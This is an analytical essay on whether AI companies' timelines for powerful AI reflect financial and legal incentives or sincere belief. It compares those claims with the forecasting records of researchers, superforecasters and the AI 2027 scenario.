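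Developers now also have enormous spending to justify. *Anthropic unveils plans for largest stock market listing in history* (Collins, 2026) quotes a warning in Anthropic's prospectus about investments "that may seem irresponsibly large at first glance". The company has promised to spend roughly $750 billion to $800 billion on computing. Its investor website lists revenue of $17 billion for the third quarter of 2026, so the commitments equal about 11 to 12 years of revenue at that rate. *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that some of the contracts require minimum payments regardless of customer demand.

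These contracts give Anthropic a reason to talk up the future, but they are also evidence that it believes what it tells investors, because it will lose a lot of money if demand stalls. They suggest only that Anthropic expects sales to grow fast, though, which is a weaker claim than that AI will outdo Nobel laureates by a particular year.

### What a late or vague date avoids

Someone who thinks dangerous AI is far off can argue that laws against it are premature. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in October 2023 that it was too early to debate existential risk before anyone could design a system that learned as well as a cat, and he called regulating AI research counterproductive. Meta also opposed such regulation. LeCun was probably sincere, since he had doubted language models for years, but his long timeline suited Meta as much as a short one suits Anthropic.

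It is harder to find a company that demonstrably softened a date to avoid alarming the public. Amodei came closest in *Machines of Loving Grace*, where he explained why he usually avoided describing a future with powerful AI. He worried that a company leader who did so would sound like a propagandist, and he avoided the term "AGI" partly because of its science-fiction associations. But he was explaining his tone and vocabulary, and the same essay named 2026 as the earliest date for powerful AI.

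Embarrassment is a more obvious deterrent. People still bring up Amodei's statement that AI would soon write 90% of code, whereas nobody can hold Zuckerberg to "now in sight". Because precise predictions carry the most risk of embarrassment, a speaker who fears it will tend to drop the date or the definition rather than choose a later year.

### What securities law does to a prospectus

Anthropic wrote its October 2026 prospectus under much stricter rules than its 2023 pitch. Ordinary fraud law covers private fundraising, and investors who sue under it generally have to show that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Section 11 of the Securities Act, which covers the registration statement for a public offering, lets investors sue the company over a materially false or misleading statement without showing any bad intent.

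Forecasts get some legal protection because they are opinions. In *Omnicare* (2015), the US Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion doesn't violate Section 11 of the Securities Act merely by turning out wrong. An opinion can still violate it if the speaker didn't hold that opinion, or misled investors by leaving out facts about its basis. Suppose Anthropic had told investors that it expected powerful AI in 2027 while its internal planning assumed 2031. The forecast would have been a serious legal risk even if powerful AI did arrive in 2027. A developer can avoid this risk by not naming a year.

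None of the passages that journalists and commentators have quoted from the prospectus gives a year for powerful AI. In one, quoted in *Anthropic's IPO statement* (Carpenter, 2026), Anthropic warns that it might notice a big speed-up in its own development only "after it has occurred". The nearest thing to a date is Anthropic's statement to investors that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatic acceleration. The 2023 pitch named the decisive years, while the quoted parts of the prospectus describe a process that might already be happening. Legal caution or weaker confidence in the dates could explain the difference.

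The filing is much blunter about danger. It warns that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" and admits that some people inside the company share this concern, according to Nolan's *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026). Such warnings are weak evidence of sincerity, because the law punishes a company for hiding a risk and almost never for listing one that doesn't materialise. The warning doesn't seem to have frightened investors either. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion, and its shares rose on their first day of trading, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026).

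The parts about the business plan are more informative. As Mowshowitz reads them, Anthropic says that it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't get AI to improve AI. The company is telling investors what it needs to succeed, and it would face legal trouble if it didn't believe what it told them. The statement supports the view that Anthropic takes recursive self-improvement seriously, but it doesn't support any particular year for it.

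Amodei's September warning about a swarm of agents carried some legal risk because Anthropic had announced in June that it had submitted a confidential draft of its filing. A company in that position may keep publishing ordinary factual information about its business, but the exemption for unlisted companies doesn't cover forecasts. The risk was probably modest, since Amodei was addressing policymakers rather than investors. Even so, he would have kept quiet if a smooth share sale had been his only concern.

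OpenAI hasn't published a prospectus. Its listing is now expected in 2027, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

### The contract that depended on AGI

For years, OpenAI's agreement with Microsoft made the arrival of AGI worth a great deal of money, because Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to the technology once OpenAI had AGI. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) traces the idea from July 2019, when OpenAI said it would license "pre-AGI technologies" to Microsoft, to April 2026. OpenAI justified it by its mission of making AGI benefit everyone rather than one investor.

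OpenAI's board was to decide when the company had reached AGI, which gave OpenAI a reason to declare it early and Microsoft a reason to want a demanding definition. In December 2024, The Information reported that the two companies had agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would reach AGI when it had systems able to generate the maximum profits owed to its earliest investors, about $100 billion. Under this definition, an extremely capable system could fail to qualify because OpenAI had priced it badly.

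That same month, Altman told a New York Times conference that AGI would come sooner than most people thought and "matter much less". The Verge pointed out that he was lowering the bar for a declaration that could release OpenAI from its obligations. Two months later, Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, called self-declared AGI milestones "nonsensical benchmark hacking". Each man defended the definition that suited his company, though that doesn't mean either was wrong.

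OpenAI and Microsoft changed the terms in October 2025. OpenAI could still declare AGI, but a panel of independent experts would have to verify it before OpenAI could stop paying Microsoft a share of its revenue. OpenAI still had a financial incentive to reach AGI early. The press had put Microsoft's share at 20%, so if OpenAI earned $50 billion a year, verification a year earlier would save it about $10 billion.

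In April 2026, OpenAI and Microsoft removed the AGI clause from their agreement. OpenAI (2026) presented the new agreement as a source of "long-term clarity". According to The Decoder, Microsoft now has a non-exclusive licence through 2032 and receives payments through 2030, so these terms end on calendar dates rather than depending on when AGI arrives.

The clause's removal allows a crude check of whether it was the main reason for OpenAI's bold talk. If it was, OpenAI should have become more cautious afterward. Three months later, Altman said that humanity was "in the singularity". The clause may have shaped the arguments over what counts as AGI, but it can't explain why OpenAI's leaders still describe AGI as near.

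### The case that the dates are promotional

In *AI Generated Business* (2024), a report for the AI Now Institute, the technology journalist Brian Merchant traced how OpenAI used the promise of AGI to attract money and talent before it had a workable way to earn revenue. An investor can judge an ordinary product against its price and competitors, but a machine that will do most human work is worth almost any sum. Its promised arrival also has to be soon, or the investor would buy something else in the meantime.

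Others see a political motive. LeCun wrote in October 2023 that Altman, Hassabis and Amodei were lobbying to capture the regulation of their industry. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this view, talk of imminent danger leads to licensing rules that only large companies can afford. Emily Bender and Alex Hanna argue in *The AI Con* (2025) that predictions of doom and of utopia both advertise the product by telling the public that it is immensely powerful.

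Marcus adds that speakers face almost no penalty for being wrong. Musk kept his investors after his 2025 prediction failed, and OpenAI set its own research intern goal, measured its own progress and graded the result. This is the most persuasive part of the case because it doesn't require anyone to lie. If speakers are rewarded immediately for naming early dates and not penalized for missing them, they will name early dates more often than the evidence warrants, and some will come to believe them.

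The political argument is weaker than the financial one. Anthropic has asked for speed limits that would bind it as well as its smaller rivals, and its relations with the government do not suggest that it has captured its regulator. Nolan describes how President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using its technology after it refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. The critics also have interests. LeCun worked for a competitor when he made the accusation, and Sacks is a technology investor who opposed the rules Anthropic wanted.

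None of this is direct evidence of when advanced AI will arrive. Merchant explains why OpenAI would repeat a claim that AGI is near whether or not it is true. That is a reason to give the claim little weight without separate evidence, but not a reason to believe that AGI is far off.

### The case that the speakers mean it

People tend to be franker in private. Emails released during Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI show its founders arguing in September 2017, years before ChatGPT, over who would run a for-profit company. Sutskever told Musk that the proposed structure could give him "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". Musk, then OpenAI's largest donor, replied that he would stop funding it until the founders committed to staying. Sutskever was writing to a funder, but he risked losing that funding by objecting to Musk's terms. His email is fairly good evidence that the founders believed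 they might build AGI, though it doesn't show when they expected to.

Some people have also given up money or careers over such beliefs. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign an agreement not to criticise it, expecting to lose shares worth about 85% of his family's wealth. (OpenAI later let former staff keep their shares.) He went on to lead *AI 2027*. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on the first stage of model training at OpenAI and then Anthropic, left the industry in September 2026 over the risks of AI, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Spent Five Years Warning That AI Could Kill Us* (2026). Anthropic's head of alignment science publicly agreed with him the next day, three weeks before the company's prospectus was due. Coxon's resignation is better evidence of how dangerous he thinks AI is than of his dates, but he probably would not have given up his career over a danger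 he expected in 2060.

People with no shares in a developer sometimes give similar dates. Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google in 2023 so that he could speak freely, said then that AI smarter than people might be 5 to 20 years away, after long assuming 30 to 50. The AI Futures Project now thinks that AI able to replace the best AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027. These forecasts are strong evidence that people selling AI are not the only ones who believe in short timelines, but weaker evidence that the timelines are right, because many of these forecasters used to work at the companies, read the same benchmarks and talk to one another. Some outsiders also have a financial stake. Leopold Aschenbrenner, whose 2024 essays popularised the forecast of AGI by 2027, runs an investment fund built around it.

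Anthropic's staff share their leaders' optimism. In *The AI expectations gap* (2026), Anthropic reported that 91% of the employees who responded to an August survey expected AI to be capable of a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, compared with 39% of US adults. The two groups largely agreed on what AI could already do, so they differed mainly about how fast it would improve.

The survey would probably have found more dissent among the people who build the models if the marketing department had invented the company's forecasts. But the respondents were employees answering their employer, and many of them held shares in it. Dina (2026) reports in *'An important barometer for investors' AI appetite'* that staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, which left them with a large interest in the company's future. The survey's claim was also easier to agree with than Amodei's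 forecast. A system could make one Nobel-level discovery by 2030 and still be hopeless at most other jobs, and that date allows three more years than Anthropic's "early 2027".

### How much the training delay shows

Companies can also back their words by giving something up. On 30 November 2026, in the second part of *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei announced that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to work on security and alignment. It had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improved. As an experiment, it would wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for capabilities research. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the delay.

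The AI Futures Project's response, *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), modelled the six-week training delay as postponing dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days. The delay by itself therefore does very little for safety, because smaller-scale research continues and researchers can apply what they learn in the meantime to the postponed model.

Its value as evidence of sincerity depends on what it cost Anthropic. At its third-quarter rate, the company takes in about $7.8 billion every six weeks. Most of that was never at risk, because customers can keep using existing models. If the delay and the pause in releases together reduced that revenue by 5%, Anthropic would have lost around $400 million. That is a lot to pay for publicity, but only half a percent of what the company had raised on the stock market eleven days earlier.

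By delaying the model, Anthropic did a little more than it had led investors to expect. Mowshowitz had concluded from the prospectus that, apart from hosting outside evaluators, the company would slow down only if the whole industry did. A company that privately expected powerful AI in the 2040s would have had little reason to hold up a model in 2026, except to look responsible, while one certain of a catastrophe within a year should have done far more. The delay fits best with people who believe the danger is real and fairly near but also fear falling behind their rivals.

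### Who chooses to work there

A sincere consensus can still be biased, because people who expect advanced AI soon have more reason to join a company that is building it. Someone who thinks language models are a dead end will probably work on something else.

The survey figures give a sense of how strong this effect would have to be. Suppose Anthropic recruited from a population in which 39% expected a Nobel-level discovery by 2030, and nobody changed their mind after joining. For the share at Anthropic to reach 91%, believers would have to be about 16 times as likely as others to join (odds of 10.1 to 1 against 0.64 to 1). That is a large difference, but Anthropic doesn't hire from the general public. If 70% of the machine-learning researchers and engineers it might hire held this view, believers would need to be only 4.3 times as likely to join, which is easy to imagine for a company whose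 whole purpose rests on the belief.

A second explanation for the gap is that staff know more. They use unreleased models every day and have watched earlier forecasts turn out too slow. A company could separate the two effects by asking new employees the question on their first day and again a year later. If their answers start at 91%, selection explains them. If they start near 60% and climb, the employees have probably learned something or picked up their colleagues' opinions. Reporting the answers of accountants and lawyers separately would also help, since presumably fewer of them joined because of a view about timelines.

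The bias could also affect formal safety judgements, such as one that relied on 16 employees' answers and that METR criticised in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*. In that case, though, the staff's optimism about the future evidently didn't make them overrate the model they were assessing.

Investors also influence which dates the public hears, because they choose which founders to fund. For example, ten equally well-informed founders might have honest estimates for AGI spread evenly from 2028 to 2046, with an average of 2037. If investors fund only the three with the earliest dates, the dates the public hears will average 2030. That is seven years earlier than the average for all ten, even though every founder told the truth.

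### Promises that help to fulfil themselves

The sociology of expectations, a branch of the study of science and technology, examines how forecasts can affect the future they describe. *The Sociology of Expectations in Science and Technology* (Borup, Brown, Konrad and colleagues, 2006) describes how a promise attracts interest and investment, influences what researchers work on, and gives organisations a reason to coordinate before the technology exists.

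Harro van Lente described how promises about technology become requirements. A group of engineers promises that a technology will be able to do something. If sponsors accept the promise, they provide money and some protection from immediate criticism. The engineers then have to deliver, and competitors feel obliged to pursue the same goal in case the promise is true. Moore's law is the standard example. Gordon Moore's 1965 observation about the number of components on a chip became a schedule for the semiconductor industry, and each company worked to keep to it partly because it expected the others to.

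A date that was too optimistic when a developer named it could become accurate because people acted on it. Anthropic used its 2023 pitch to seek money for chips, and more chips speed up AI progress. OpenAI openly intends its March 2028 target to work this way by organising its own staff.

This effect has limits. By Mowshowitz's count, Anthropic had raised $141 billion by October 2026 and still had $131 billion of it, so most of the money can't have bought any progress yet, though it did make the computing contracts easier to sign. Money also buys insights much less reliably than it buys chips. If powerful AI needs a new idea, a widely believed date may even delay its arrival by drawing everyone into the same line of research.

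Donald MacKenzie's *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), a study of missile guidance, found that the people who produced the technical knowledge were well aware of its uncertainties. Managers and users who were committed to the programme, but a step away from the work, were much surer of that knowledge. If AI companies are similar, chief executives will be more confident about dates than the researchers who train the models. Anthropic could check this by breaking down its survey results by job.

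### Whether dates follow the money

If incentives determined the dates developers name, those dates should change when the incentives change. A company would name earlier years, or use firmer words, while raising money than at other times. It would give investors earlier dates than it gave regulators who might restrict it. People who left the company would name later dates once they had nothing to sell.

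No published study appears to have tested this systematically. Armstrong and Sotala compared experts with non-experts, but didn't look at who was raising money at the time. A rough test is possible for Anthropic, which has raised money often and made many claims that name a date.

| Money raised | Claim made around that time | Compared with earlier claims |
|---|---|---|
| $3.5 billion, March 2025 | "We expect" powerful AI by late 2026 or early 2027 | Firmer |
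| $13 billion, September 2025 | Clark confirms that Anthropic still holds roughly this view | Unchanged |
| $30 billion, February 2026 | Amodei's hunch of one to two, or one to three, years | Later and vaguer |
| $65 billion, spring 2026 | Clark gives an AI that builds its own successor at least 60% by the end of 2028 | Later, for a similar capability |
| $81.3 billion, November 2026 | Amodei warns in September of a dangerous swarm within 6 to 12 months | Near, but a different capability |

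The pattern doesn't fit the simple theory. Anthropic's firmest wording appeared within days of a funding announcement, but its dates moved later during two of the next three rounds, when far more money was at stake. The table can't settle the question, because five rounds are very few and companies talk to investors for months before an announcement. Anthropic also raises money so often that a little over half of all days between March 2025 and November 2026 fell within six weeks of one of these five events, so a claim made on a random day would probably have looked well timed.

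Fortune (2026) noted that in June Anthropic warned that AI might soon improve itself and urged an industry-wide pause "just as" it prepared to go public. A critic could call the warning promotion, since Anthropic was telling investors how powerful the technology was. But companies don't usually promote a product by calling for a halt to its development. Critics can make almost any statement look self-serving if they choose its audience afterwards, so a fair test has to specify beforehand which claims would count as promotional.

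People who have left AI developers are a better source of evidence, and the few well-known cases go against the simple theory. Kokotajlo kept publishing short timelines after he left OpenAI, and Hinton's estimate remained far shorter than his old one after he left Google. Both, though, were unusual in leaving because of the danger. People who left for a university or a bank would be more useful to ask, but nobody has collected their views.

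OpenAI's listing offers a chance to test properly whether its leaders' dates are promotional. A researcher could first decide how to code the capability, the year and the strength of the wording, then record every dated claim by those leaders from now until a year after the shares start trading. They could also track a developer that isn't raising money over the same period, to account for news that shifts everyone's dates. If OpenAI's leaders named earlier dates before the sale and returned to later ones after it, while the other developer's dates didn't change, that would be much stronger evidence of promotion than critics have produced so far.

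## How company forecasts compare with everyone else's

Readers who distrust a company's dates usually have to rely on someone else's, which may be less accurate. By late 2026, many predictions by AI researchers, superforecasters, the public and independent research groups could be checked against what had happened. Most of these forecasters had expected slower progress on tests of AI ability than actually occurred. Most of the bold predictions about jobs and business did not come true.

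### What makes a comparison fair

Comparing forecasts fairly requires asking everyone the same question on the same date and counting all the answers, not only the famous misses. Even a few weeks can matter. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes a survey about the coming year that ran from 30 November 2024 to 20 January 2025. During those weeks OpenAI announced its o3 model, and the best score on FrontierMath, a set of extremely hard mathematics problems, rose from 2% to 24%. Anyone who answered in January had a large advantage over someone who answered in early December.

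The usual measure of a forecast's accuracy is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. Suppose a bold forecaster gives an event a 90% chance and a doubter gives it 30%. If it doesn't happen, the bold forecaster scores 0.81 (0.9²) and the doubter 0.09 (0.3²). If it does happen, the bold forecaster scores 0.01 (0.1²) and the doubter 0.49 (0.7²). Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25 either way.

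If each forecaster repeats their own forecast for many events and half of those events happen, the bold forecaster's average score is 0.41 and the doubter's is 0.29 (lower is better). The bold forecaster scores better only if more than 60% of the events happen.

Company leaders rarely state a probability, so nobody can calculate a Brier score for most of their predictions. A prediction that something will happen "by 2025" is wrong if it happens in 2026 but right if it happened in 2023, so a list of such predictions can show that leaders expected progress too early but not that they expected it too late. Surveys that collect median dates or expected scores can reveal both errors.

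### Todd's review of eighteen months

In October 2026 Todd, a writer who had argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, compared how well different groups had forecast AI progress over the previous 18 months. Superforecasters and the general public had underestimated progress the most. AI experts had done better but had also underestimated it. Company leaders were almost the only ones who had been too optimistic, and only slightly. When they said something would happen in six months, assuming it would take six to 18 months would have been fairly accurate.

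Several of Todd's cases come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey that the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. He joined the panel that August.

| Measure | Forecast | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
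| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined yearly revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

Todd's two benchmark forecasts were higher than most people's but still far too low. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* reported that only the most optimistic quarter of superforecasters expected scores of 60% or more on LiveCodeBench Pro's hard problems by 2030. Of Todd's five formal forecasts, three fell within the range he had given and two predicted much slower progress than occurred. Only his median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue by the end of 2026 may prove too high.

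He gives two reasons for his mistakes. In early 2025 it wasn't clear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often picked a number halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also hadn't fully appreciated that a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark can take as much improvement as a rise from 10% to 20%. Someone who sees the first rise and expects the same improvement to lift a score of 10% to only 12% will be badly wrong.

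The six-to-18-month rule fits Amodei's prediction that AI would write 90% of code, at least at Anthropic. It is hard to apply to longer forecasts, because 18 months of evidence can't show whether the rule means that any wait can triple or that a forecast can be up to a year late. Anthropic gave its early-2027 date for powerful AI about two years ahead, so the latest arrival date would be around the start of 2031 under the first reading and early 2028 under the second.

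The assessment is also informal. Todd marked his own forecasts, and he judged company leaders' loosely worded statements without scoring them. Progress also sped up during the period, which favours optimists. Many readers had accused Todd of falling for AI companies' hype, so the finding suits him, though he openly says his own forecasts were too slow.

### Formal scores for researchers and superforecasters

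AI Impacts has surveyed AI researchers four times, beginning in 2016, according to the *FAQ* about its survey method. In the first survey, 352 researchers estimated when AI would reach each of 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* later judged these early estimates "just right".

Levermore (2023), in *Scoring forecasts from the 2016 "Expert Survey on Progress in AI"*, similarly found that the researchers had the pace of progress about right on average. Their probabilities implied that about nine milestones would be reached by early 2023, and ten were. Their Brier score, where lower is better, was 0.19. It would have been 0.26 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times further away, or 0.27 if they had put every milestone 1.5 times nearer.

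The researchers were less good at telling which milestones would come first. Ten of the 32 milestones (31%) had been met, and someone who knew that share in advance and gave each one a 31% chance would have scored about 0.21, only slightly worse than the researchers did. AI had moved faster than they expected in writing and coding, and slower in games and robotics. Levermore also had to judge several outcomes subjectively, and he rounded probabilities down, which made the researchers look more cautious than they were.

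Forecasters did worse in the next big test, a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute in which 169 superforecasters and specialists answered 172 questions about AI, climate, nuclear weapons and disease. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the forecasts on the 38 questions with known answers. Three of the AI questions were about benchmarks (MATH, MMLU and QuALITY), and one asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, which it did in July 2025.

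On average, superforecasters had given these four outcomes a 9.7% chance and AI specialists 24.6%. For the Olympiad gold, the figures were 2.3% and 8.6%. If the four outcomes are scored as yes-or-no questions, superforecasters get a Brier score of 0.82 and specialists 0.58, both far worse than the 0.25 they would have got by saying 50% each time.

Across all 38 questions, however, the two groups were almost equally accurate. Both overestimated progress in green technology, the specialists by more. The specialists expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 a kilogram in 2024, superforecasters expected $4.50, and it cost $7.50. Superforecasters seem to be sceptical of fast technical change in general, which made their forecasts more accurate for hydrogen but less accurate for AI.

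Individual forecasters of both kinds in the tournament failed to beat two simple formulas, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. The median of many people's answers was much more accurate than a typical individual's answer, but it didn't clearly beat the trend formula. A company leader who wants credit for special insight should therefore make more accurate forecasts than that formula does.

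### A survey that nearly got 2025 right

The survey that Dean and Lifland describe, which Epoch AI reviewed, had 421 respondents, mostly early in their careers. Half expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030, so the respondents' timelines were much closer to AI companies' than to superforecasters'.

| Measure | When the survey began | Median forecast for the end of 2025 | Result |
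|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research problems; experts score 1) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% |
| Cybench (security competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% |
| OSWorld (simple computer use) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% |
| FrontierMath | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Yearly revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
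| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.6% |

Respondents came close on most of the benchmarks and were almost exactly right on two. They underestimated revenue by nearly half, partly because the survey used an outdated starting figure. Revenue at the end of 2024 was closer to $6.4 billion, but even tripling that would have given only $19.2 billion.

Some forecasts were wrong because respondents distrusted the companies. Many expected developers to avoid reporting high Cybench scores, because a model that is good at hacking attracts scrutiny. Similar distrust may have affected a question about OpenAI's risk ratings. The median respondent gave a 30% chance that OpenAI would raise its rating for chemical, biological and nuclear dangers from medium to high, and it did. Respondents' bigger mistake on that question was underestimating how much useful help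 the models would give people with little training.

The respondents' forecasts for 2025 do little to settle the longer dispute over timelines, because people who expected human-level machines by 2030 predicted the year's events about as well as people who expected them later. In the 2022 tournament, forecasters' accuracy on short-term questions also had almost no correlation with their estimates of long-term risk. Forecasters can agree about next year's benchmark scores and still disagree by decades about how soon human-level machines will follow.

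A forecaster who does well on one year's questions won't necessarily do well on the next year's either. Cotra came third among the 421 forecasters, but the forecast she made a year later for software tasks in 2026 looked much too low within two months.

### The largest miss, in mathematics

Surveys of AI researchers predicted that AI would solve a famous mathematical problem decades later than it did. VentureBeat's *Survey says there's a 50% chance AI beats humans at all tasks* reports that the 2023 survey put a solution to something like a Millennium Prize problem 27 years away, or about 2050. Todd reports that in December 2024, more than 1,000 researchers who had published at leading conferences gave a median of about 2054. OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution less than two years later, in September 2026.

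Someone whose median is 2054 may still have thought 2026 possible, so a median can make people look more surprised than they should be. On the forecasting site Metaculus, 17 people had a median of December 2035 but put a 26.5% chance on a date before 2030. Metaculus' *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also required the AI to work independently and the proof to appear in a peer-reviewed journal, which can take years.

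LEAP's forecasters came closer than the researchers but were still far off. They gave a 20% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or help greatly with one, by 2030, according to Aigazine's *LEAP Experts Forecast 18% of Work Hours AI-Assisted by 2030*, and a 60% chance by 2040, according to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025). If the 20% is spread evenly from mid-2025, it implies about a 5% chance by September 2026. Todd gave 7% by the end of 2027 and calls that forecast "woefully off".

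Panellists who gave higher probabilities often cited Hassabis, who had said in January 2025 that his company and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, and might need a year to a year and a half. Those who gave low probabilities mostly ignored this remark or dismissed it as corporate talk. A rival company published a solution 20 months after he spoke, about two months later than the end of his range, but his claim was still a far better guide than the researchers' median.

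Eric Schmidt, the former Google chief, also forecast well. In July 2025 he predicted that world-class AI mathematicians would probably emerge within a year. According to Todd, the AI critic Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy".

Some bold forecasts about mathematics were still too early. Aidan McLau's 60% chance of a solution during 2025 earns a Brier score of 0.36. *Will an AI system solve one of the remaining Millennium Prize Problems*, a Metaculus question by clearthis and Caracoa, covered the period before July 2025. Its 73 forecasters gave a 1% chance and scored 0.0001. Their deadline was six months earlier, so the two scores aren't strictly comparable, but the doubters were right about 2025, even though most were wrong about 2026.

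### How "AI 2027" has held up

The AI Futures Project's scenario is unusually easy to grade because it made many numerical predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in February that the quantities it predicted were moving at roughly 65% of the predicted pace. A preliminary estimate in July, based on more data, was about 75%. A year of the scenario would take about 18 months at the February pace and 16 months at the July pace.

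The overall figure averages some very different results:

- SWE-bench Verified was well behind. The scenario had 85% by mid-2025 and the best model scored 74.5%.
- OpenAI's revenue was slightly ahead, at about $20 billion a year against a predicted $18 billion.
- Company valuations ran about four months late. The scenario had $500 billion in June 2025, and OpenAI reached it in October.
- METR's 80% time horizon was on pace against one curve from the group's model, but at only two-thirds of the pace of the curve it had originally published, which contained an error.

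The result also depends on the method of averaging. Counting each prediction separately, instead of grouping predictions by category, gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84% for the February data. These figures call for some caution because Lifland and Kokotajlo helped write the scenario they were grading, but they published every verdict in a spreadsheet.

The scenario described the path the group thought most likely, but their median dates were later, so a pace below 100% doesn't show that their forecasts were overoptimistic to the same degree. The scenario was still more accurate than most forecasts of the time, and Todd ranks it among the best.

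### The sharp change in November 2026

The group's own forecasts have moved both earlier and later. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Kokotajlo's median date for the full automation of coding had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. One reason was faster growth in METR's time horizon. Claude Opus 4.6 had also impressed Kokotajlo so much that he lowered his estimate of the time horizon needed for full automation from three years to one. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) used better methods but gave almost the same dates.

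Less than three months later, the dates had moved much earlier. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all thought that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027. The term means roughly that a company would do better with only AI researchers than with the world's best human researchers and no AI. Before this update, Kokotajlo, who had expected it soonest, gave it only a 50% chance of arriving before 2029. They also gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work would exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume that nobody deliberately slows development much.

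The main cause was METR's October study of Anthropic. They used it to calculate that AI was progressing at 1.7 times the historical rate. In August, even Kokotajlo's settings for their model had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November. The result put the real world about five months ahead of *AI 2027* on this measure, although events overall had been running behind the scenario.

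They then projected forward in several ways. Extending the speed-ups that staff report for their own work gave mid-2028. Extending the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI handles gave late 2027. Their full model, restricted to runs that matched the 1.7 figure, gave a median of February 2027, though the date moved later when they also required the runs to show a smaller speed-up in May. They could not confidently explain why the model had been so wrong before.

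The update openly explains what changed and why, but it relies heavily on METR's study, whose estimates are uncertain and whose key evidence is mostly redacted. The projections also share inputs, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it appears.

Still, these forecasters don't sell AI models, and their dates are now earlier than those of some companies, such as OpenAI's target of March 2028. Readers can therefore no longer dismiss a date of 2027 or 2028 as one that only companies give.

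### A panel that expects it around 2050

Many other informed people expect AGI much later than the companies do. In the LEAP survey of April and May 2026, the median forecast for AGI was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026).

These dates apply only if AGI arrives this century, which both groups gave an 80% chance. Multiplying the medians (0.8 × 0.5) gives a rough overall chance of 40% by 2050. The experts also gave a 25% chance by 2039 under the same condition, or about 20% overall.

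The panel's milestone requires a system that is on sale, beats a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and costs no more than five times as much as the human labour. Panellists estimated when most of the panel would agree that this had happened, which could be some time after it did. An AI could take over research inside one company years before that, so the 2027 and 2050 forecasts are for different events.

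Different definitions explain only part of the gap. The AI Futures Project's milestone, automating all white-collar work, is about as broad as the expert panel's, and the group gives it roughly even odds before 2028. At a steady rate, the panel's 20% by 2039 would imply about 3% before 2028. The two groups disagree mainly about whether AI that speeds up AI research will quickly become good at everything else.

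The panel also answered the survey before the autumn's mathematical results and METR's study of Anthropic, so a fair comparison would need a new one. The panel's short-term forecasts already looked too low. Experts expected AI's 80% time horizon to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and superforecasters expected 3.5. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR put a preview version of Anthropic's Mythos at 3 hours 6 minutes. Todd had forecast six hours and still thought that reasonable in October.

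The experts' median date for an 80% horizon of eight hours was 2030. Reaching eight hours from just over three requires about 1.4 doublings, which would take five months at METR's latest pace and less than ten at the old pace of one doubling every seven months.

Superforecasters may also have underestimated how quickly AI would improve at forecasting. Their median answer in an earlier LEAP survey was that AI would beat the superforecasters' score on ForecastBench, a forecasting test, by 2028. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* (2026) objects that the institute's short summary gave a misleading impression of the full report. According to de Neufville's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), AI agents had probably matched skilled human forecasters on the test by July 2026.

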